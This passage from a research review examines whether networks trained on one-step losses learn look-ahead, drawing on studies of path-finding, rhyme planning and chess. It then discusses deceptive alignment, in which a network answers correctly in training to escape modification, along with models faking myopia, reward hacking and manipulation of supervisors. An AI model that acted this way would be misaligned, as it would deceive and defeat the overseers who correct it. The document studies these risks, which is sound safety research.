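In *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task*, Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024) trained a six-layer transformer with 1.2 million parameters to find paths in trees with 16 nodes, where each node has at most two branches. The input lists the tree's connections, then the goal and the root. The model has to output the path from the root to the goal, one node at a time. At a fork, the model can't tell from the two branches alone which one leads to the goal, so it has to use connections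 further along.

The model gave the complete path correctly for 99.7% of 15,000 trees that it hadn't seen in training. Brinkmann and colleagues found that it works backwards. Suppose that the root is node 3, the goal is node 9, and the path between them is 3 → 5 → 12 → 9. To choose the first step, the model does the following:

1. In the first layer, it copies the start of each connection to the position of its end. The position for "9" in the connection 12 → 9 now also contains "12". The model also copies the goal, 9, to the last position of the input.
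2. In the second layer, an attention head at the last position looks for the connection that ends in 9 and fetches its start, 12.
3. In the third layer, another head looks for the connection that ends in 12 and fetches 5.
4. The next head fetches 3, which is where the path starts, so the model outputs 5.

Each layer after the first climbs one level of the tree, so six layers can cover five connections. To test this, the researchers replaced a head's output with the same head's output from a different tree. The two trees shared only the node that the researchers expected the head to have reached. If the head carries nothing else that matters, the replacement should not reduce performance. For paths of up to five connections, the model kept nearly all of its performance.

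For longer paths, the model also works backwards from other nodes and stores these partial paths at positions whose tokens it no longer needs, such as commas. It then joins them at the last position. When Brinkmann and colleagues replaced the stored partial paths, performance didn't change for paths of up to four connections and barely changed at five, but it fell on longer ones. The last two layers add a rule of thumb that favours branches which don't end immediately, which helps when the goal is too far away and the model has to guess.

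This is a clear case of look-ahead learned from next-token training, and the researchers traced its mechanism more completely than anyone has traced one in Leela. However, the model was trained only on small trees, and its input used one token for a node at the start of a connection and a different token for the same node at the end of one. The detailed analysis also covers only inputs that list the connections from the leaves up to the root. A language model trained on ordinary text may solve such a problem differently or not at all.

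### A simpler graph that defeats the same training

Next-token training fails on a graph that looks easier. In *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) used a *path-star*, a graph in which several separate arms lead away from a central node. The input lists the connections in random order, followed by the centre and the goal, which is the end of one arm. The model has to output the path from the centre to the goal. Its only real decision is which arm to enter, because each arm has only one way forward.

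Bachmann and Nagarajan trained a small transformer from scratch, a pretrained GPT-2, and Mamba, a network without attention, on 200,000 graphs each. All of them reproduced the training answers perfectly. On new graphs of the same shape, they picked an arm at random, which gives 50% accuracy with two arms and 20% with five. Training the models that needed less compute for up to 500 passes through the data made no difference.

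The cause is a shortcut that teacher forcing allows. Suppose the right path is 3 → 5 → 12 → 9. When the model predicts 12, its input already contains the 5, so it only needs to find the connection that starts at 5 and copy its other end. It can predict 9 from 12 in the same way. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the *Clever Hans cheat*, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's involuntary cues. The cheat is easy to learn, and once the model learns it, the loss for every node after the first is close to zero.

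Only the first node, 5, still provides a useful training signal, and that signal is poor. To predict this node, the model has to work backwards through the whole arm. If it gets one step wrong, it ends up at an arbitrary node, and the loss is no lower for the steps it got right. If there were ten candidate operations for each of five steps, the model might have to try 100,000 combinations. Bachmann and Nagarajan prove a result of this kind under simplifying assumptions. In practice, the models seem to have memorised the first node of each training example.

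Three further tests support this explanation:

- When Bachmann and Nagarajan gave the trained models the first node of a *wrong* arm, almost all of them followed that arm to its end, except on graphs with many arms, where training was difficult.
- When they reversed the answer, so that the model had to start at the goal, even models trained from scratch learned the task. Every step then has only one possible continuation.
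- When they replaced the true path in the input with dummy tokens, the cheat became impossible. Most models then couldn't even fit the training data, but on some of the easier graphs they learned to choose the right arm. A GPT-2 model learned the nodes nearest the goal first, as it would if it was working backwards.

The networks can therefore represent the solution, but they don't learn it from ordinary next-token training. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) repeats the result on path-stars of several sizes and adds that the first node is hard to learn even in isolation. The easy nodes therefore have to provide practice in working backwards, and leaving them out is not enough.

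This also suggests why the trees of Brinkmann and colleagues are easier. A path through a tree usually passes several forks. At the fork just above the goal, the model has to trace back only one step from the goal, and at the fork before that perhaps two. The model can learn from the easy forks the operation it must repeat at the hard ones. A path-star has only one fork, which is as far from the goal as possible. *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (Frydenlund, 2025) likewise concludes that the task is hard because it is too minimal for the model to break into parts. It also presents several changes that let ordinary decoder-only transformers solve the task.

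*How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (2026) makes a more direct comparison by extending the two-armed star to binary trees, where the model can't find the next node from the previous one alone. With next-token training, accuracy stayed at 50% on the star, but models began to learn the trees and did better with more data or at larger sizes. Models trained to predict several tokens at once solved the star too. Whether next-token training produces look-ahead thus depends on whether the data allows an easier way to reduce the loss.

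How far ahead a trained model computes may also depend on the task. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) measures how much information a model's activations on the input share with its later states. This amount falls quickly after the next token for text generated from a formal grammar, but stays high or even rises for path-finding. The measure doesn't show that the model uses the information, but the difference between tasks is a reason not to assign a network a single look-ahead depth.

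### Rhymes chosen before the line begins

Rhyming poetry is a similar test in ordinary language, because the last word of a line restricts the words before it. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examines how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku continues a couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Its most likely second line is "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers expected the model to write word by word and pick a rhyme at the end.

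The researchers trained a second network to reproduce the output of the model's MLP layers using 30 million *features*. Only a few of these are active at a time, and many respond to one recognisable concept, such as the word "rabbit". The researchers then traced which features contributed to a given output. At the line break before the second line, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active. Features for the sound of "grab it" had activated these features, which in turn contributed to "rabbit" at the end of the second line.

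Because the second network only approximates Claude, the researchers checked this account by intervening on Claude itself:

- **Where the choice sits.** They suppressed "rabbit" and "habit" and added a feature for "green" at one token at a time. The last word changed only when they did this at the line break.
- **The words in between.** The "rabbit" feature also contributed to the word "like", which prepares for a comparison with an animal. Suppressing it led to wording that suited "habit" instead.
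- **Other poems.** They added "rabbit" or "green" in 25 randomly chosen poems. In 70% of cases, the line ended with the added word.

In one of these poems, the first line ends in "light" and the new second line reads "Upon the meadow's verdant green." The second line no longer rhymes, but it leads naturally to "green." This is good evidence of look-ahead, because information about a later word changes the words before it. It doesn't show planning in the stricter sense of Bush and colleagues, which requires the model to evaluate its plans. Two candidates are active at once, but the experiments don't show how Claude chooses between them or whether it evaluates how well each would fit.

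How often this happens is also uncertain. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Either their method missed planning in the other poems, or Claude doesn't always plan. More generally, they say their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that they chose their published cases from the successes. The test on 25 poems is less selective, but it shows that Claude can write towards a word researchers impose. Claude may do this more reliably than it chooses a word itself.

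### Smaller models that improvise

Several groups have since looked for the same mechanism in open models, and the clearest results for small models are negative. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* reports that Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with about 2 billion parameters, solves the same rhyming task by improvising. On short programming problems, the model sometimes plans and sometimes improvises, and it can switch between the two from one token to the next.

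Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, used four models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters to repeat the test of where an intervention works. In six of seven combinations of model and features, the intervention worked only at the token right before the rhyme. In the seventh, it worked only at the token before that. At the line break, it had no effect on the rhyme. The added word became likely enough to change the text in only two combinations, with probabilities of 48% and 85%. Random features also had their greatest effect right before the rhyme, though it was far smaller, so the location of the effect is weak evidence about when these models choose a word.

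In another experiment, Jacopin intervened at the line break and let the models write the whole line. In one set of 720 lines, the added word came first in 703, and the rhyme at the end stayed the same. This makes the result for Claude more impressive, because a strong push towards "green" could make a model write "green" as soon as possible, but Claude writes it at the end of the line.

Jacopin may have chosen the wrong features, since he selected those that directly promote a rhyming word, whereas Lindsey and colleagues found theirs by tracing a finished poem backwards. He therefore added a test that doesn't use features, replacing all activations at the line break with those from a nearly identical poem with a different rhyme. The rhyme changed in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the intervention. This rules out a strong dependence on the line break in these models, but a model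 could still look up the rhyme directly at the end of the earlier line. Jacopin calls his findings a boundary condition, not a refutation.

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* finds that kind of look-up in larger models. It tested five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on 985 first lines of couplets. In the larger ones, features for the rhyming sound are active at the end of the first line but have little effect on how the model starts the second. Near the end of the second line, other features indicate that the line is almost over, and attention retrieves the sound from the first line.

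When the researchers replaced the sound with that of another couplet, the 8- and 14-billion-parameter models switched to the new rhyme up to about 40% of the time. Without any intervention, the largest model rhymed about 60% of the time. To test whether the models also prepared for the new rhyme, the researchers cut the last word from the original and altered lines and let the models complete both while still pushing them towards the new sound. The models produced the new rhyme about equally often after either line. The intervention had changed the earlier words, but not in a way that made the new rhyme easier to reach. The models keep track of a sound they will need, but there is little evidence that they choose earlier words to prepare for it.

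### Evidence that look-ahead grows with size

The same Qwen models do look ahead over shorter distances. After "Someone who handles financial records is", the correct next word is "an" only because "accountant" follows it. The 14-billion-parameter model got "an" right in more than 80% of such cases, while the two smallest always chose the more common "a". Features for "accountant" were active before the article. Switching them off made the models worse at predicting "an", and amplifying them fivefold made models that had been failing much better at it. Neither change had much effect where "a" was correct, so the models seem to need the later word mainly when it requires the less common article.

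The smaller models can fail even when they have computed the later word. In a similar task, models below 14 billion parameters computed that one dog was left but did not use that answer to choose the verb, and wrote "there are 1 dog".

Larger Qwen models also show some signs of preparing words further ahead. In a small minority of couplets, features for a word were active slightly before it appeared. For example, features for "night" were active before the phrase "in the night". When the researchers added such features to the models' activations on children's stories, the models often wrote a whole phrase that suited the word, and larger models did so more often. The effect was sensitive to the strength of the intervention.

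Probes also provide some evidence of planning. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) reports that probes can decode the rhyme well at the line break, and much better there than at the words after it, but only in the larger Qwen, Gemma and Llama models. By itself this is weak evidence of a plan, because the first line already determines the sound, so a probe may be reading what the model has just seen instead of what it is about to write. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports evidence of implicit planning in small models too, including words that help the line reach its rhyme, across 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters.

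The studies test for different things, so their results conflict less than they seem to. A model that stores the rhyming sound and uses it seven words later passes a test of whether the stored sound influences the last word, but fails a test of whether the words in between lead up to the rhyme. It may also fail Jacopin's test if it stores the sound somewhere other than the line break. On the strictest of these tests, the evidence is strong for Claude and mostly negative for Qwen models up to 14 billion parameters. A trend with model size is plausible but not established beyond short phrases.

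Size may not be the only difference. Claude 3.5 Haiku was trained further after next-token prediction, so its rhymes don't show what next-token training can produce on its own. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* suggests why further training could encourage look-ahead. Under teacher forcing, a model that fails to predict "an" is given the right article anyway and can continue with "accountant". A model trained by reinforcement on its own text has to continue from "a", so looking ahead helps it more. However, *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* finds that further training to follow instructions refined planning that Gemma-2-2B already had, rather than creating it. Repeating the line-break interventions on one large model before and after its later training would show whether the same holds for rhymes.

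## What the findings say about how far ahead a network cares

Networks in all three domains compute something about later steps, some of them after training that scores only one output at a time. This does not show that such a network cares about later steps, meaning that it would give up something now for the sake of a later outcome. A one-step loss favours look-ahead only because later events help to determine the right output now. The mate on h4 affects the loss only by making knight to g6 the right answer, and nothing the network does in later positions changes its score for that answer. Similarly, a chess commentator who wins a prize for every move he guesses correctly in someone else's game may calculate seven half-moves deep without caring who wins.

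Look-ahead could still be some evidence of a longer goal. Suppose (the figures are invented) that, before anyone looks inside a network, there is a 60% chance that it only recognises patterns, a 39% chance that it looks ahead just to answer correctly, and a 1% chance that it looks ahead to win games. Finding look-ahead rules out the first possibility and raises the other two to 97.5% and 2.5%. The chance of a longer goal has more than doubled, but it is still 39 times more likely that the network looks ahead just to answer correctly. To change that ratio, researchers need a situation in which a network whose goal is to win acts differently from one whose goal is only to answer correctly.

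### A network that predicts and a network that wants to win

Two hypothetical chess networks, the Predictor and the Winner, look ahead equally well. The Predictor gives each move the share of visits that a tree search would give it. The Winner does the same, except where another move gives it a better chance of winning. In training positions they almost always give the same answers, because the search favours moves that win.

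The Predictor and the Winner differ when the opponent often falls for traps. Suppose the search, which assumes strong replies, gives 80% of its visits to a quiet move that leads to a draw, 5% to a trap that loses against the best reply, and 15% to a third move. This opponent falls for the trap nine times out of ten. If a win counts as 1 and a draw as 0.5, the trap is worth 0.9 and the quiet move 0.5. The Predictor still gives the quiet move 80%. The Winner swaps the two probabilities and gives the trap 80%. Its cross-entropy loss is 2.69, compared with 0.61 for the Predictor, but it will probably win the game.

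Supervised training on fixed positions never rewards this trade. The training game is already over, so no opponent can fall for the trap, and the network's output doesn't affect the next example. However far ahead the Winner looks, it incurs the extra loss of 2.08 and gains nothing, so training pushes its output back towards the quiet move.

However, training corrects the Winner only where its answers differ from the Predictor's. If both sides play well in the training games, gullible opponents hardly ever appear, and the two networks have almost the same loss. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) describes the same problem with a maze. An agent gets a reward for reaching a door, and every door in training is red. An agent that seeks doors and one that seeks red things earn the same reward, and they behave differently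 only when the doors are blue and something else is red. So a one-step loss doesn't push a network towards a longer-term goal, but one could still develop as a by-product.

A network could also have a longer-term goal about prediction rather than winning. For example, it might exchange queens against the search's advice because positions with fewer pieces are easier to predict. *Open Problems in Myopia*, a post that the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger co-wrote, calls an agent *time-limited myopic* if it gives no weight to later time steps. Such an agent never imitates poorly now to make later imitation easier, and training on fixed positions doesn't reward doing so. Next-token training comes slightly closer to rewarding it, because it adjusts earlier activations to improve predictions of later tokens, but under teacher forcing, predicting a worse token never makes the rest of the text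 easier to predict.

Sokoban is different because the discounted return rewards the agent for sacrifices, such as forgoing a push in the corridor levels. The agent behaves as if its goal extends beyond the present step, as expected from its training. A goal that extended beyond the training horizon would be more interesting, for example if the agent gave up points in one level to gain more in the next.

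None of the look-ahead studies tests a network on a sacrifice whose benefit comes only after its training horizon. In the puzzles from *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, T82 gives up a winning move that it finds in its middle layers, but this doesn't settle how far ahead the network cares, because the Predictor and the Winner should both have played that move.

### Search without a stored objective

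Hubinger and colleagues call a system an *optimizer* if it searches internally through possible outputs or plans for those that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. They call a trained network that does this a *mesa-optimizer*, and its objective may differ from the one its developers trained it on. A system can produce a useful result without being an optimizer. A bottle cap, for example, keeps water in a bottle because its designer did the optimizing.

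They expected chess to favour learned search. If developers could train an ordinary network to play chess well without an external search, they wrote, it would plausibly have to learn something like a tree search. They support this with a simple model. A task has N kinds of situation, each of which needs its own policy. Training supplies P bits of optimisation, where one bit halves the set of candidates. It spends f(x) bits on building a network that can do x bits of optimisation itself when it runs, and spreads the rest over the N situations. Each situation then gets

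(P − f(x))/N + x

If each bit of run-time search takes 20 bits to build (an invented figure), adding one gains 1 bit and loses 20/N bits, so search gives a net gain once N exceeds 20. The model is crude, as Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge, and it ignores the tactics that many chess positions share. But it has no term for the training horizon, so it predicts learned search equally for a one-step loss and a long-term reward.

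The Leela findings only partly support this prediction. T82 looks ahead in sharp positions, sometimes along two lines, but nobody has shown that it searches a tree. T82 is even less likely to be an optimizer in the full sense. In his online post, Jenner points out that a network could search using rules specific to chess without representing the objective of winning. If T82 works this way, it has no internal objective for researchers to find or replace, so neither the Predictor nor the Winner describes it well. Jenner thinks Leela is quite unlikely to have an objective that someone could swap for another, though his team didn't look for one.

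This is largely why Jenner calls the results "only mildly useful for AI safety". The usual safety reasons for studying learned search concern a general procedure with a compact objective, which could be directed at a different end if the objective changed. Jenner never expected to find one. He estimates that only about 20% of his motivation for the project came from wanting to find an example of learned search and to know whether it occurs naturally. He also told Filan that the signs of look-ahead in Leela are unusually clean because chess is a simple domain, and that internal planning in a language model might look quite different. His assessment of the results' usefulness seems fair as far as goals are concerned. The results matter more as a counterexample to the belief that short-sighted training produces shallow computation.

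### Right answers now, wrong answers later

Hubinger and colleagues worry most about a goal that extends beyond training. In *deceptive alignment*, a network performs well in training so that training doesn't change its objective. In their example, a robot is trained to go to corner A, but its objective is to reach corner B as often as possible over five rounds. Training covers only the first two rounds, and it corrects the robot's objective if the robot goes to the wrong corner. If the robot goes to B in the first round, training corrects its objective and it reaches B only once. If it goes to A in both training rounds, it can go to B in the remaining three.

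A deceptively aligned network gives the right answers in training and the wrong ones afterwards, the reverse of the Winner's trade. A one-step loss doesn't penalise this, because every answer it scores is right. The argument that training pushes the Winner back towards the quiet move is therefore no reason to think training prevents deceptive alignment.

But deceptive alignment requires much more than look-ahead. According to Hubinger and colleagues, the network's objective must extend across changes to its weights, and the network must have some model of what training selects for and expect the threat of modification to end. They think such a long-term objective is most likely where training encourages it, for instance where actions have permanent consequences in later episodes. T82's input is a chessboard, which contains no information about the network's training, and its training positions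 are fixed, so its outputs have no lasting consequences. Look-ahead might help a network work out that waiting would serve its objective, but it doesn't supply any of these conditions by itself.

A network that cares only about its present answer gains nothing by waiting. In *Towards a mechanistic understanding of corrigibility* (2019), Hubinger, writing as evhub, therefore proposed *myopia* as a safeguard. A myopic agent considers only how best to answer its current question. He pictures this as a "stop gradient", a boundary in the agent's model of the world that its optimisation doesn't cross. He hopes an overseer could verify such a boundary by inspecting the network. He doesn't claim that myopia alone makes a system safe. The task must also be safe to do well, and developers need other methods to guard against goals that merely happen to fit the training data.

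In the comments on that post, Hubinger describes how an imitator that isn't myopic could go wrong. If it learns to imitate a person who consults it, it could return a blank answer so that from then on it only has to predict the person, and not its own contribution as well. He also warns that a competitive model might pretend to be myopic. Another researcher, Abram Demski, objects that a short horizon may still be too long, because a system with a one-second horizon would use up the world's resources in half a second if this helped it in the next half second. TurnTrout, another commenter, thinks the safeguard has the "wrong shape" and would prefer to penalise an agent for gaining power.

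Look-ahead is compatible with Hubinger's proposal, which allows a network to compute what lies beyond the boundary but forbids it to choose answers for the sake of what lies there. But look-ahead makes it harder to verify that a network is short-sighted. If short-sighted networks computed nothing about later steps, an overseer could check for such computation. T82 would fail this check even if it had no goal beyond its present answer. The overseer would have to find out *why* a later move affects the output. Tracing a head such as L12H12 isn't enough, because such a head could carry information about the rook move on h4 back to the knight move on g6 in both the Predictor and the Winner.

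### Far-sighted approval for single actions

Short-sighted training can also be useful even if the agent thinks ahead. A supervisor scores each action by how good it seems in the long run, and the agent learns only from that score, regardless of what happens later. Filan (2025) discusses a recent version, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), with David Lindner of Google DeepMind. MONA is meant to counter multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent takes several steps to earn a high reward in a way its developers didn't intend.

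Critics of such training object that it leads to the same behaviour as ordinary reinforcement learning. Let M(s,a) be the supervisor's approval of action a in state s. For any such M, an agent that maximises its discounted return makes the same choices if its reward is

R(s,a,s′) = M(s,a) − γ max_a′ M(s′,a′)

where s′ is the next state. For example, suppose an action has an approval of 5, the best action in the next state has an approval of 4, and γ is 0.9. The reward is then 5 − 3.6 = 1.4, and the return for acting well afterwards is 1.4 + 0.9 × 4 = 5, the same as the approval. If the approval reflects long-term value, an agent benefits from working out long-term consequences under either kind of training.

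The critics also think the approach demands more of the supervisor, who has to predict consequences instead of waiting to see them. It was easy to reward the Go program AlphaGo for winning, but judging each of its moves in advance would have required someone who already understood them. The critics are also not convinced that the approach prevents manipulation. They imagine an agent that writes a novel one paragraph at a time and plans to fill it with propaganda. To judge the opening paragraph, the supervisor has to predict the rest of the book, and the propaganda they predict may sway them.

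Defenders reply that mistakes matter less when a person approves individual actions. For example, an agent in a boat-racing game learned to circle because this earned points, but a person watching would not have approved any of those turns. Defenders also doubt that small errors in many separate judgements would add up to a dangerous plan.

Both sides already accept that a network can learn to look ahead from short-sighted training, so look-ahead in Leela is an example of this and doesn't decide between them. The visit shares are a one-step target that reflects long-term value, as far-sighted approval would be, and T82 learned to look ahead while being trained to match them. The two sides disagree about how supervisors go wrong, which the chess experiments don't address.

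Carlsmith argues that training models to pursue long-term goals makes them more likely to develop goals that extend beyond the training episode, even in short episodes designed to induce long-term optimisation. A one-step target that rewards far-sighted moves arguably resembles this. On his view, the foresight needed to match the labels may matter, as well as how far the training signal reaches. This is a remote concern for a network that sees only chessboards, but it would be more serious for a system that takes actions in the world.

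### Testing learners for sacrifices

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested directly whether learners with short-sighted training act for later gains. They built tasks in which a learner can improve its future results by giving a worse answer now. They call an incentive *hidden* if the learner doesn't act on it, and *revealed* if the learner would learn to act on it given enough capacity and training.

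In their reinforcement learning test, an agent plays the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move:

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −½ | −1 |
| Cooperated | ½ | 0 |

Whenever an agent cooperates, it lowers its score by half a point in the current round and raises it by one point in the next. An agent that always cooperates earns 0 per round, and one that always defects earns −½. The researchers set the discount factor to 0, so the agent should learn to defect.

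Their supervised test is closer to Leela's training. A learner with no inputs predicts two random numbers that each average zero, so the best prediction for both is 0. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other is no longer random in the next step and becomes easy to predict. Assuming that other number has a variance of 1, a prediction just above 0.5 adds just over 0.25 to the expected squared error now and removes 1 in the next step.

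Learners given ordinary training passed both tests, with almost no sign of either sacrifice. Krueger and colleagues then added *population-based training*, a common way of tuning training that runs many learners at once and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. With large populations and frequent replacement, the learners often cooperated or made the false prediction, even though each learner's training was still short-sighted.

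The table of rewards shows how selection can have this effect. A learner that switches from cooperating to defecting earns ½ once and −½ in every round after that. A steady cooperator earns 0, so it soon has a higher total, and selection copies it. When the researchers replaced selection with an outer training loop that counted total reward, the agents also cooperated, but only if the loop covered more than one round.

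Agents sometimes cooperated even without an outer loop. Krueger and colleagues trained agents with *Q-learning*, which keeps an average reward for each action, and again counted only the present reward. In 10 of 30 runs, the agent cooperated most of the time. They attribute this to the agent usually repeating its last move. It therefore mostly sees cooperation after cooperation, which earns 0, and defection after defection, which earns −½, so cooperating looks about as good as defecting. The failure occurred only when the researchers forced a particular starting state and gave the agent an invented memory of a bad result from defecting. Otherwise, every agent learned to defect.

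These learners are tiny. The policy in the main prisoner's dilemma test has a single parameter and can't represent a future round, yet it gives up reward now and collects more later. T82 represents future moves but hasn't been shown to give up anything for them. Computing ahead and acting for later gains can therefore each occur without the other. This makes look-ahead even weaker evidence of a longer-term goal than it seemed, because a network that only recognises patterns could also act for later gains. Cooperation by one of the tiny learners doesn't show that it has a goal either, since selection or a misleading average is enough to explain its behaviour.

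The results also mean that the loss alone doesn't determine a network's training horizon. Any process that selects networks by their later results extends it. If Leela's developers trained several networks on one-step targets and kept the one that won the most games, they would favour the Winner over the Predictor, but only slightly. Picking the best of eight networks gives only three bits of selection, far less than many rounds of population-based training. Still, developers who rely on short-sighted training should also check how they tune and choose their models.

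Krueger and colleagues tried to remove the incentive with *context swapping*, which moves the learners between copies of the environment so that one learner's sacrifice benefits another. This brought the results of both tests close to those of ordinary training. However, with ten learners and replacement after every step, up to 20% of moves were still cooperative.

It didn't work in their third experiment, a simulated news recommender that predicts which article a user will click on. Each recommendation makes that type of user more interested in the topic, and users who like what they see return more often. Population-based training made the predictions more accurate, but it also changed the users' interests and the mix of users faster and further. When compared at equal accuracy, it caused more change than ordinary training only above 60% accuracy. The researchers wrote these effects on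 users into the simulation, so the experiment shows that a training method can increase them, but not how strong they are in real recommenders.

Similar tests on language models are less developed. Murphy and a co-author ran an initial experiment on whether fine-tuned language models steer towards later outcomes. They expected models to become less short-sighted after reinforcement learning from human feedback, because this training scores whole answers instead of single tokens. That is a sound reason to expect models to make sacrifices within an answer, much as the Sokoban agents do within a level, but it doesn't imply that they have a goal extending beyond the answer.

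Researchers have also proposed giving language models the prisoner's dilemma test from Krueger and colleagues. The results would be harder to interpret than for a learner with one parameter. A model that cooperates may only be continuing the text as a far-sighted character would, in which case it is predicting the next token accurately and sacrificing nothing. Setting the task in an invented language unlike anything in the training data might make such imitation less likely.
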